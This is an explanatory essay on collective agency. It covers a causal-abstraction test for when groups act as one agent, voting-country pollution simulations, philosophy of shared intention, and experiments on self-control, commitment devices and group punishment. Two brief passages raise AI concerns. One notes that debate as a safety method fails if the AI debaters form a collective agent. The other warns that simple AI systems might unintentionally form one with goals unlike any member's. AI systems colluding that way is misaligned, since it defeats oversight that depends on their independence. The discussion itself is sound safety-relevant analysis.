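Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever the forecast says rain. If forecasts became worthless, she would change her policy and stop following them. A machine that opens an umbrella whenever the forecast says rain would keep doing so, because its policy never changes. Jørgensen and colleagues count a decision-maker as an agent with a given utility function if its policy is always a best response, meaning that no other policy would give it a higher expected utility, whatever the other mechanisms are.

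Causal abstraction defines when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. It requires a translation from the detailed model to the simple one, for both outcomes and changes to the mechanisms. We can then make a change in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the change and make it in the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities, including when we change nothing. The abstraction is "strong" if every change we could make in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

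### The actor and the critic

For example, suppose the actor in the actor-critic system has two actions. Action 0 leads to a good state 20% of the time, and action 1 does so 70% of the time. A reward of 1 arrives 90% of the time in the good state and 10% of the time in the bad one. The critic's objective is to minimise its squared prediction error, so it predicts the average reward for each action, which is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 0 and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action 1. The actor's objective is to maximise the critic's prediction, so it takes action 1.

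A single agent that wanted the reward would do the same. If we swap the rewards so that the bad state gives the reward 90% of the time, the critic's predictions become 0.74 and 0.34. The actor then switches to action 0, as the single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models match for any such probabilities.

This solves a puzzle about the system's incentives. Researchers have a method for reading an agent's incentives off a diagram. It suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, since the actor's objective depends only on the critic's number and the critic's only on accuracy. Yet the system as a whole steers towards whichever state is rewarded. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a diagram with one agent might describe the system better, but they gave no argument for this.

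The one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it doesn't cover changes made directly to the critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions at 0.26 and 0.66 and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep taking action 1, whereas a model of a reward maximiser would predict a switch. The pair acts as one agent only while the critic can correct its predictions.

### Groups that fail

Players who share a goal can still fail to coordinate, as Petersson's example showed, and such a pair fails the test. Suppose both get 2 if both choose option 1, both get 1 if both choose option 0, and neither gets anything if they choose differently. Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, so the pair might settle on option 0. The one-agent model rules that out, because a single agent choosing for both would always pick option 1.

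The pair passes the test if each member instead chooses as though moving first and assumes the other will respond as well as possible. Both then choose option 1, as a single agent would.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot be non-trivial agents, meaning agents whose policy differs in at least two situations. If all the parts behind a group's decision have fixed policies, like the umbrella machine, and the simple model distinguishes all the different things the decision might depend on, then no strong abstraction can turn the group into a non-trivial agent.

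The test needs the condition about keeping different inputs apart because a description that groups them together can make a fixed policy seem to change. For example, a clerk might approve every red form and reject every blue one. If the forms change from mostly red to mostly blue and our records leave out their color, the clerk will seem to have become stricter.

The result doesn't apply to groups whose members adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues offer it only as a first example of its kind, and they hope such results could help with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against one another. Debate is useful only if the debaters are real opponents, so it would be reassuring to prove they cannot form a collective agent. But training changes a debater's policy when the rewards for winning change, so a proof for debaters in training would require a stronger theorem.

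### Two countries by hand

The main demonstration concerns countries that set their pollution levels by vote. The simple model treats each country as one agent with the utility function

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all countries. A and B describe what the country gains from polluting, with the gains tailing off as q grows, and D describes the harm it suffers from the total. A country does best at the point where slightly more pollution would neither help nor hurt it, which gives

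q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

Suppose two countries have A/B of 8 and 4, and D/B of 0.5 each. Adding their two equations gives Q = 6 − Q, so the total is 3. The first country produces 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the second produces 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If a tax lowers the first country's A/B to 6, the total becomes 2.5, and the outputs become 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 and 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. The second country now pollutes more, although its goals haven't changed, because extra pollution does it less harm when the total is lower.

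An observer who saw only the original outputs couldn't work out these goals. The second country's output of 0.5 fits an A/B of 4 with a D/B of 0.5, but it also fits an A/B of 1 with a D/B of 0, meaning the country doesn't mind pollution at all. When the tax on the first country lowered the total by 0.5, the second country's output rose by 0.25, so its D/B must be 0.5. If it didn't mind pollution, its output would have stayed the same.

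### Five countries and 1,000 voters

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each citizen's utility function had the same form as the one above, with randomly drawn parameters. The interventions lowered citizens' liking for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. For each intervention, the researchers calculated what the countries would do from every citizen's preferences. They then trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's A/B, and used the formula to predict each country's pollution.

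They tried three voting rules. To see how these differ, imagine a country of three citizens whose favourite pollution levels are 1, 2 and 6. Each citizen's utility falls with the square of the distance between the actual level and their favourite.

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their whole utility function and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, which is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights. Here that level is 3, the average of the citizens' favourites. Payments between citizens make honest reporting each citizen's best policy. In the usual version, citizens pay for any loss their report causes the others. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle favourite, 2. Under the random dictator rule, the country picks one citizen by lot and adopts that citizen's favourite, so the result is 1, 2 or 6.

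The table shows the average absolute error, summed over the five countries, on 500 interventions the network had not seen in training. The baseline always predicts what the countries would do without the intervention.

| Voting rule | One-agent model | Baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves** | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| **Median vote** | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
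| **Random dictator** | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

For scale, under the first rule the citizens' average preferences imply total pollution of roughly 8 before any intervention. The one-agent model is exactly right for that rule, because a sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as the country's. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. The model isn't guaranteed to be exact for median voting, but it still predicts the results well. One likely reason is that a country with 99 or more voters nearly always has several close to the middle, so the result shifts smoothly as preferences change.

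The one-agent model fails under the random dictator rule because the ruler keeps changing. In each draw the country has a single goal, that of the citizen drawn, and the model would be exact if the same citizen ruled permanently. But in the country of three, the result can jump from 1 to 6 between draws even if nobody's preferences change, and a model can't predict these jumps without information about who was drawn. The network did worse than the baseline in all five countries, probably because it learned chance patterns in the training draws.

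### How much a low error shows

A low error is weaker evidence of agency than it looks, because we have so much freedom in choosing the translation. If the two countries had responded to the tax on the first by producing 3 each, we could have explained that too, by saying that the tax had raised both countries' A/B to 12. If we can choose a new A/B for each country after every change, we can fit any outputs. To learn anything about agency, we have to limit what a change can do, for example by requiring that a tax in one country leave the other's goals unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues say that such limits must come from the context.

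In the simulation they assumed that the interventions left D/B unchanged. But their network was given the changes to all 1,000 citizens and could set each country's A/B freely. Its success with median voting therefore shows mainly that pollution depends on the citizens' preferences in a regular way, which the random dictator rule prevents. The baseline is also easy to beat, since it ignores the intervention. A network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming that countries have goals, would be a harder comparison. The evidence that a country acts as one agent is stronger under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, because the mathematics shows independently that the one-agent model is correct.

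The choice of utility function also affects the result. A country with a stable goal would fail the test if the formula couldn't express that goal. The simulated countries are more likely to pass because their citizens' utility functions have the same form as the one assumed for countries. Jørgensen and colleagues put simplicity ahead of realism and call the exercise a proof of concept.

Whether a group passes also depends on which changes the observer tries. The simulation only reduced the citizens' liking for pollution, and only within a fixed range. A country that passed might still behave differently if its citizens grew fonder of pollution or began to distrust the vote. The models also assume that everyone has settled into an equilibrium, but AI agents that learn from one another can cycle without ever settling.

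Finally, a constant utility function fits any behavior, because every policy is a best response for an agent that values all outcomes equally. Requiring the agent to be non-trivial excludes systems whose policy never changes, but not systems whose policy changes erratically.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the test to groups of language models, but experiments on such groups have so far used other tools, such as measures of the information shared between members' behaviour.

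### Groups that share an intention

Many philosophers think that whether a group acts together depends on what its members intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle attributes the difference to each dancer's intention about what "we" are doing.

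The behavioural test counts even the picnickers as a collective agent, at least until the shelter is too small for everyone. As long as they don't get in one another's way, they do exactly what a single agent would do if it wanted to keep them all dry. We could still tell the two groups apart by stopping the rain, since the picnickers would stop running and the dancers would carry on. Counting the picnickers as one agent does no harm if the aim is prediction, but it is far from what people usually mean by acting together.

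Michael Bratman argued that people carry out their own plans by declining to reconsider them. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he extends this idea to groups, using the example of two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they go together, and that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of a car. Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to one another along the way. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

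Bratman claims that these conditions are sufficient for a shared intention, but doesn't claim that they are necessary. The travellers don't need the same reasons for going. He also limits the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) includes two people singing a duet but excludes an orchestra with a conductor. His account therefore doesn't cover domination, whereas a permanent dictator is an easy case for the behavioural test.

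In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Margaret Gilbert sets a more binding condition: people share an intention when and only when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". On her view, one person can't cancel the commitment without the others' agreement. B would therefore wrong A by reopening their two-day deal, but B might still do it.

Knowing intentions can also help with prediction. If I know the travellers meet Bratman's conditions, I can expect one to help when the other struggles with the luggage, even if I have never seen that happen. A behavioural test, by contrast, supports predictions only about the kinds of change it covers.

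List and Pettit's conditions concern states of the group as a whole and don't require the members to share any intention. Their example of a simple agent is a robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) objects that describing the robot as an agent explains its movements but doesn't make it one in the full sense, since it has beliefs and desires only metaphorically. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency. The objection matters if we want to blame a group or trust its promises, but it gives no reason to expect worse predictions.

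Accounts based on intention also have awkward cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses people who jointly cause severe environmental damage as a side effect of their separate projects. Nobody intends the damage, so philosophers disagree about whether causing it counts as something the people do together.

The two polluting countries are a numerical example. Let B be 1 and D be 0.5 for both. Their outputs of 2.5 and 0.5 are exactly what a single agent would choose if it added up both countries' gains from polluting but subtracted the harm to only one of them. The match still holds after the tax on the first country. For changes of this kind, then, the pair behaves like one agent with a goal that neither country has. Both would be better off producing 2 and 0, which would raise the first country's utility from 9.25 to 10 and the second's from −2.75 to −2. Jørgensen and colleagues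 worry that several simple AI systems might likewise inadvertently form a collective agent whose goals differ from those of every member.

### Not knowing how many agents there are

People often have to guess which others are acting as one agent. In *Agency Equilibrium*, Newton (2019) studies how all the players in a game behave when outsiders can't tell who is acting together. He takes as given which players act together on each occasion and what they then pursue, so he doesn't test whether a group is an agent.

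In one of his games, three people each choose High or Low. Anyone who matches at least one other person gets 2 for High or 1 for Low, and anyone who matches nobody gets 0. If all three act separately, they can get stuck on Low, because a person who switched alone would get nothing. Now suppose anyone acting alone thinks there is a probability p that the other two are acting as one agent, in which case both would choose High. High is then worth at least 2p to the person acting alone, and Low at most 1 − p. If p is above 1/3, High is better, so everyone chooses it, even when all three are acting separately.

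In another of Newton's games, even a tiny chance that some players are acting as one changes what everybody does. Similarly, if one of three competing firms suspects that its two rivals have formed a secret cartel, it expects them to restrict their output, so it produces more itself. If all three firms suspect this of their rivals but no cartel exists, they produce more in total than they would if each knew the others were independent. An observer who correctly treated the firms as three separate agents but ignored their suspicions would therefore underestimate their output.

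## Experiments on people: willpower, commitment devices and group cooperation

Jørgensen and colleagues could test whether their simulated countries acted as single agents by changing each citizen's preferences and seeing how the country responded. Nobody can do this with a person's sub-agents, such as a dieter's selves at lunchtime and at midnight, or question them separately. Experimenters instead vary when people choose, how many choices they make at once, and whether they can rule out some options in advance.

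### Whether people change their minds

In the most common test, people answer two questions on the same day. In a study by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, the larger of two sums always came four weeks after the smaller one. When the smaller sum was available at once, 82% of people chose it, but only 37% did when it was 26 weeks away. Ainslie and Monterosso describe a similar experiment by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein, in which more than 90% of participants switched from the smaller cash reward to the larger one as the delays to both grew.

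Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) point out in *Four days later in Cincinnati* that such answers don't have to mean that anyone will change their mind. Suppose a boy wants to buy his girlfriend a present for her birthday in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because the larger sum would come too late. He also prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26 weeks, because both would come after the birthday. When week 26 arrives, he will still want to wait for the $110. Doubts about whether a promised payment will arrive can produce the same pattern. To detect a real reversal, researchers have to ask the same person about the same two rewards at two different times.

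Few had done so, and their results conflict. In 1983 Ainslie and Varda Haendel asked 23 patients in a substance abuse programme to choose on a Monday between a sum paid that Friday and 25% more paid the Monday after. On Friday the patients could choose again, and the most common change was from the larger sum to the smaller one. But patients who had seen the procedure before would have known that their first choice wasn't binding, so they may have given the answer that sounded responsible. In 2009 Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler ran a nearly identical study with 38 business students and found that most changes went the other way. Read and colleagues suspect that the members of each group discussed the choice with one another, and that these discussions pushed the recovering addicts and the business students in different directions.

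They ran their own two experiments by email. Participants chose between a smaller amount and a larger, later one, usually in Amazon vouchers, several weeks ahead and again just before the smaller amount was due. Each participant chose alone and had no reason to think the first choice was provisional. If people discount hyperbolically, more of them should switch to the smaller amount than away from it, but switches in both directions were equally common.

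Experiments with food fit the theory better. Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had people choose a snack a week ahead and then choose again immediately before eating it. Most people changed their choice, and nearly all of those who did had planned to eat fruit but took chocolate or nuts. But hyperbolic discounting explains the change only if the pleasures of junk food come sooner than those of fruit, which Read and van Leeuwen assumed and didn't measure.

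Money may be a poor test, since someone who receives a voucher today can spend it later. In 2015 the economists Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger compared people's choices about money with their choices about when to do tedious work. They found clear signs of extra impatience about the present in the choices about work, but only weak signs in the choices about money.

Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, reports that in some studies about half of adults also make financial choices that fit an exponential curve better than a hyperbolic one. He argues that they presumably discounted hyperbolically as children and later learned to compensate. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute with adults, because he can treat consistent choices as a sign of successful self-control. Evidence from animals and young children is more useful to him.

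### Choosing for a whole series

Ainslie's theory also predicts that people will be more patient when they bundle their choices. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this with students in 2001. They first used an auction to find the smallest immediate reward that each student preferred to a larger, later one. The students then faced that choice five times, about a week apart. One group chose afresh each time, and another had to choose once for all five occasions. A third group also chose afresh each time, but the experimenters suggested that their first choice would probably predict the later ones.

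Students who chose once for the whole series took the larger rewards more often, both with money and with slices of pizza. The suggestion had a weaker effect. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, report that it was statistically significant for food but not for money. In a later experiment by Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, the same suggestion had a significant effect when smokers chose between sums of money. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* counted four bundling experiments on people, three with positive results.

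In these experiments, five payments added up to five times as much money as one. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the students may have become more patient only because more money was at stake. Stein and Madden therefore kept the totals fixed. They recruited 252 American adults online and asked them to imagine choosing between a total of $500, starting now, and a total of $1,000, starting later. Each total came in one, three or nine payments. With three payments, for example, a participant might choose between receiving about $167 now, after three weeks and after six weeks, or about $333 after three, six and nine weeks. The researchers adjusted the delay until the participant valued the two options about equally.

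The table shows how long a typical participant was willing to wait for the first of the larger payments. The last column shows the wait that Ainslie's formula gives for someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment.

| Number of payments | Observed wait | Wait implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 266 days | 266 days |
| **Three** | 443 days | about 407 days |
| **Nine** | 715 days | about 653 days |

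The formula does well on average, considering that it uses only how patient people were about a single payment. It does much worse for individuals, whose observed waits typically differed from the predictions by a factor of about seven. The method was coarse, since it could record only 32 different delays. The money was imaginary, and some of the choices were hard to take seriously, since the longest possible delay would have put the ninth payment 225 years away.

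In *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018) found strong support for bundling. Their experiment used real money and was designed to separate bundling from the effects of larger sums and of committing in advance. Their statistical model allowed for exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, so the finding doesn't depend on assuming that everyone has the hyperbolic curve Ainslie proposes. Bundling also appears to work for unpleasant outcomes. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that it had a larger effect on smokers when they considered future losses than when they considered future gains.

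Rats also wait for a larger reward more often when one choice determines several rewards. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats two levers. One delivered sugar water immediately, in an amount that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. The other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each press determined one reward in half of the 72 sessions, and three in a row, six seconds apart, in the other half. When the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres, so that neither lever was the obvious choice, the rats waited substantially more often in the three-reward sessions. The difference was statistically significant in both the first 36 sessions (p < 0.001) and the last 36 (p = 0.03).

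Rats haven't been taught to value patience and presumably don't know what an experimenter hopes to find, so the result is good evidence that delayed rewards add up in roughly the way Ainslie describes. It isn't evidence that rats have personal rules, because once a rat had pressed a lever, the apparatus delivered all three rewards and the rat couldn't change its mind. The students who had to choose for five weeks at once couldn't change their minds either.

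The evidence is thinner for the people who received only a suggestion and had to rely on themselves. Thinking about later choices can even make people less patient. In some experiments, people who saw a tempting choice as the first of several similar ones showed less self-control than people who considered it alone. They could choose an unhealthy breakfast today and plan on a healthy one tomorrow. Ainslie's theory allows for this, because not everyone will treat today's choice as a precedent, but the theory then needs to predict who will.

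### Resolve, effort and habit

In his 2021 article, Ainslie distinguishes two things people call willpower. One is resolve, in which a person treats the present choice as a test case for many later ones. The other is suppression, in which she keeps her attention off the temptation or dampens her appetite for it. He compares resolve to saving an unpopular measure in a legislature by attaching it to a more popular bill. He compares suppression to a chairman saving the measure by refusing to call on its opponents, which works only while the chairman keeps the floor.

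Most laboratory research concerns suppression, because it is easier to produce on demand. Later results count against the idea that suppression uses up a limited store of willpower. Psychologists used to believe this because people who had just done one tiresome task gave up sooner on the next. However, people who merely expected a tiresome task later showed the same drop in persistence, though they hadn't yet used anything up. When researchers repeated the original experiments with better controls for bias, the effect was small or perhaps absent. These findings don't show that people resist temptation by treating choices as precedents.

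Ainslie offers several pieces of evidence for that. Addicts who lapse after abstinence often report a sudden collapse of confidence in their ability to resist. In a 1977 experiment, alcoholics who believed they had drunk alcohol then felt craving, whether or not they really had drunk any. This result fits his view that a lapse does harm through what people conclude about themselves from it. It also fits a simpler account, in which people who think they have started drinking expect more alcohol soon and begin to want it.

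He also cites research on smokers who never smoke in certain situations. Orthodox Jews who abstained on the Sabbath had no urge to smoke that day, and flight attendants had none during flights, though both groups had strong urges at other times. Ainslie takes this to show that a resolution requires no effort once a person is sure she will keep it. But flight attendants are forbidden to smoke on board by their employer, so certainty seems to be what removes the urge, whether it comes from a personal rule or an employer's ban.

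Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann tried to observe self-prediction directly. They had 200 adults do long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart. Before the first session, participants said how much work they meant to do, how much they thought they would do, and how far they expected the first session to change their forecasts for the second. If people treat their own behaviour as a precedent, they should expect to learn from it, but the participants showed little awareness that they would. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their forecasts as resolutions. He concedes that the bundling experiments, too, "have not been dramatic", and blames their short series and small rewards. He and Monterosso had written in 2003 that controlled experiments on the process were probably impossible.

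Other researchers think that the most successful form of self-control is habit. Someone who always runs at eight o'clock doesn't have to decide. Ainslie agrees that she may stop deliberating, but thinks that calling this a habit obscures what keeps her running. Repetition alone doesn't seem to fix people's behaviour, since several attempts to make their responses rigid through practice failed. If she always puts on her left shoe first, she can start with the right one tomorrow without consequence. But if she skips a run because she doesn't feel like it, she may soon stop running, even after hundreds of runs. If she skips one because of a storm, she will probably go the next day. Ainslie thinks the excuse matters because she uses the missed run to predict whether she will keep running. A psychologist could test this by comparing people who had missed the same number of runs for good or bad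 reasons, though less motivated people would probably have more bad reasons anyway.

Brain imaging might help distinguish resolve from suppression. When people resist a temptation, activity usually rises in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and disrupting this region makes them choose immediate rewards more often. In one experiment, men could see a mildly appealing erotic picture at once or a more appealing one after up to ten seconds. The region was less active when they could commit to waiting than when they had to keep resisting. Ainslie predicts that a firm resolution would reduce activity in the same way. In 2021 this was a proposal for future research, and it would be difficult to test, because a person who didn't find the picture tempting would also show low activity.

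Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept Ainslie's distinction between resolve and suppression but argue that both take effort. They say the cases he calls effortless are habits that earlier resolve produced. Ross (2021), who has worked with Ainslie on bundling, argues in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* that Ainslie gives too much weight to delay, because animals rarely meet choices that differ only in when they get to eat, and people have to cope with uncertainty as well as waiting.

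In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie notes that none of the 26 commentators seemed to dispute hyperbolic discounting, but that some thought other models would predict the same behaviour. For example, a person may prefer $60 today to $100 tomorrow because the $100 might never arrive, or because something desirable within reach excites her. The bundling experiments therefore support the claim that people choose more patiently when choices are bundled, and they fit Ainslie's mechanism, but other mechanisms could also explain the results.

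Studies also disagree about how much willpower of any kind achieves. *Willpower is overrated* cites studies of everyday life in which people who tried to resist a temptation succeeded less than half the time, although other studies found better results. *Willpower is a form of, but not synonymous with, self-control* (2021) instead recommends acting before the temptation arises.

### Deadlines, locked accounts and deposits

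Committing in advance doesn't require much sophistication. Ainslie showed in 1974 that some pigeons will peck a key whose only effect is to stop a small, immediate food reward from being offered later, leaving them with a larger, delayed one. The same pigeons take the small reward whenever it is available. Rats will also commit in advance to a small electric shock when they would otherwise put it off and receive a larger one. Ainslie notes that people do something similar when they buy tempting food in small packets even though large ones are better value.

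In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported a study of 99 professionals taking a course at MIT. Everyone had to write three papers and lost 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, while students in the other set their own. Most of those students chose earlier deadlines than they had to, even though making all three papers due on the last day of term would have given them the most freedom with no penalty. But the class with evenly spaced deadlines got better grades, which suggests that the students who set their own didn't choose the best ones. The students weren't assigned to classes at random, so something other than the deadlines may explain the difference.

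In a second experiment, Ariely and Wertenbroch had sixty students proofread three texts over three weeks. The students' pay rose with the number of errors they found and fell with each day of delay. A third of the students had evenly spaced deadlines, a third set their own, and a third had a single deadline at the end. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own, and then those with the single deadline.

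In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested a stronger device with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 present and former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so a client with no self-control problem had little reason to want it. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive the offer than in the control group.

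That average includes everyone who turned the account down. If the offer made no difference to them, the effect on those who accepted was about 285 percentage points, more than three times as large. A bank deciding whether to offer the account needs the average. The larger figure is a better measure of how a locked account affects the people who want one, but it doesn't show what would happen if the bank locked everybody's savings.

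The bank study also offers some evidence about why people signed up. Its survey asked clients to make hypothetical choices between an earlier and a later sum of money. Some were more impatient when the earlier sum was immediate than when both sums were distant. Women who answered this way were more likely to open the account, as one would expect if they foresaw a conflict with their later selves. The researchers didn't find the same clear pattern among men.

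The gap between an offer and its effect is even clearer in a study of smoking. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers an account in which they could deposit money for six months. Those who then passed a urine test got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. Among everyone offered it, the share who passed the test was 3 percentage points higher than in the control group, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at 12 months.

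If the offer helped only those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11), a large effect for a treatment that pays for itself. But nearly nine in ten smokers declined the offer, and we can infer little about them from this result. Some may not have wanted to quit, and others may have expected to fail, which would have made it sensible to turn down the deposit.

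### Who chooses to be bound

People who expect their later selves to want something else can bind those selves in advance, but they may choose too weak a commitment. In the Philippines, Anett John tested savings contracts that required regular instalments and let clients choose their own penalty for stopping. About 27% of those offered the contract accepted it, and the offer raised average savings considerably, but 55% of those who accepted broke the contract and paid the penalty.

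Anyone who predicted that these clients would meet the goal they had signed up to would have been wrong about most of them. John argues that many failed because the penalties they chose were too small to overcome the temptation. Her survey measures suggest that people who understood their own inconsistency well were less likely to sign, probably because they could see that the contract was too weak for them. So the people who accept a commitment device may not be those who need it most or those who know themselves best, and average savings can rise even when most clients pay a fine and get nothing for it.

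Food choices raise the same doubt. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* describes a programme in which 389 people ordered groceries a week ahead from a list of 20 foods. On the day of delivery, the driver unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items. People could have ordered any of the resulting baskets originally, so those who made exchanges had changed their minds. In later weeks, the researchers asked them beforehand whether they wanted to keep the option to exchange. About half preferred to give it up, but those who had changed their minds earlier were, if anything, less likely to do so.

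Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) found a more basic problem when they offered contracts to 1,248 members of a gym. For example, members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option could only restrict them, yet many chose it, and it did make them exercise more. But about half of those who chose a contract for more visits also chose one that paid out only if they went *fewer* than a certain number of times.

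It is hard to think of a set of sub-agents that would want both. Some people might worry about exercising too little and also about exercising too much, but probably not as many as chose both contracts. Carrera and colleagues conclude that some people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or chose them more or less at random. Others may have wanted to please the experimenters. The researchers estimate that the contracts left members worse off on average, and that paying people for each visit would have been a better way to get the same increase in exercise.

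Not all demand for commitment is a mistake, since noise can't explain why the locked savings accounts raised balances for a year. But the share of people who accept a contract is a poor measure of how many foresee a conflict with their later selves. Researchers could measure this better by subtracting the people who also accept the opposite contract, or by asking how much people will pay to commit. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment on tedious work, most participants chose to commit when it was free, but very few would pay even 25 cents to do so.

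### Groups that can punish

Groups face a version of the same problem, but their parts are separate people. Economists study it with the public-goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for several players. In a well-known version by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), each of four players receives 20 units of money. For every unit a player puts into a common project, each of the four receives 0.4 units. Each contributed unit therefore returns 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

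Each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32 if all four contribute everything, and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the others get 24 each. Whatever the others do, a selfish player does best by keeping the money, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing.

Fehr and Gächter had 240 students play six rounds in this form and six more in which players could punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Punishing cost one unit and took three from the punished player. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. A selfish player would therefore never punish, because it costs money and any improvement in the punished player's behaviour would benefit only the people that player met later. If everyone expected this, nobody would fear punishment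 and contributions would be as low as without it.

Players did punish others, mostly those who had contributed less than average. Without punishment, contributions fell over time, and in the last round about three-quarters of players gave 5 units or less. With punishment, contributions rose, and in the last round about three-quarters gave 15 or more. Enforcement doesn't have to be very expensive. A player gains 12 units by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, so the other three players can make this unprofitable by spending five units on punishment, which takes away 15. They can split the five units, or spend nothing if the threat alone is enough.

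A group whose members contribute nearly everything acts much like a single agent maximising the group's earnings. The match isn't exact, because a single agent would never pay to reduce its own earnings, as the group does when one member punishes another. In short games, the cost of punishment can use up most of what the group gains from cooperating. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found in 2008 that when the game lasted 50 rounds, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it, because players seldom needed to punish anyone in the later rounds.

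Punishment does not always support cooperation. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 places around the world, this time in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. Participants everywhere punished those who gave little. In some places, they also punished people who had given at least as much as they had themselves, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from about 18 out of 20 units in Boston to about 6 in Athens. Participants punished cooperators more often in societies with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against behavior such as tax evasion.

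Players can use punishment to fight as well as to support cooperation, so the power to punish doesn't by itself commit them to cooperate. The rules of the game don't determine which they will do. Someone who knew only the payoffs would have predicted the same behavior in Boston and Athens.

Groups can do better if they first decide who may be punished. Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2009) let groups vote on whether members could punish those who contributed less than average, those who contributed more, or both. No group voted to allow punishment of high contributors. Most eventually allowed punishment of low contributors only, and these groups had high contributions and high earnings. Some individuals may still have wanted to punish high contributors, but the majority vote prevented them.

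Groups that vote for a rule may be more cooperative to start with. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) separated this from the effect of voting itself. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma and voted on whether to fine players who defected while their partner cooperated. Sometimes the computer ignored the vote and decided at random whether to introduce the fine. Among people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, those whose group had chosen it cooperated more than those who got it from the computer.

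The payoffs were identical, so the vote must have changed behaviour in some other way. Players may have taken it as a sign that others meant to cooperate, or people may feel more obliged to follow a rule they helped to make. The second explanation is close to Gilbert's view that people who jointly commit themselves have obligations to one another. In either case, the same rule can lead to different behaviour depending on whether one part imposed it or all agreed to it, so a group's incentives alone may not be enough to predict what it will do.

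### Whether a person has parts like a group

The four players in the public-goods game are separate people, so the experimenter can ask each one what they want, change one player's payoffs or replace a player. In the experiments on self-control, researchers infer the sub-agents from one person's choices. A locked savings account shows that an arrangement made in January can change what someone does in June, but this doesn't establish that the person's January and June selves are two agents.

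Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2001 that one agent with constant preferences can also want its choices restricted. In their theory, people care about which options are available as well as what they get, because resisting temptation is unpleasant. Suppose a salad is worth 5 to someone and a cake is worth 3, but having the cake within reach and not eating it makes her worse off by 1. She eats the salad either way, but ends up with 4 if the cake is there and 5 if it isn't. She would therefore give up anything worth less than 1 to have the cake removed, although she would never eat it and never changes her mind.

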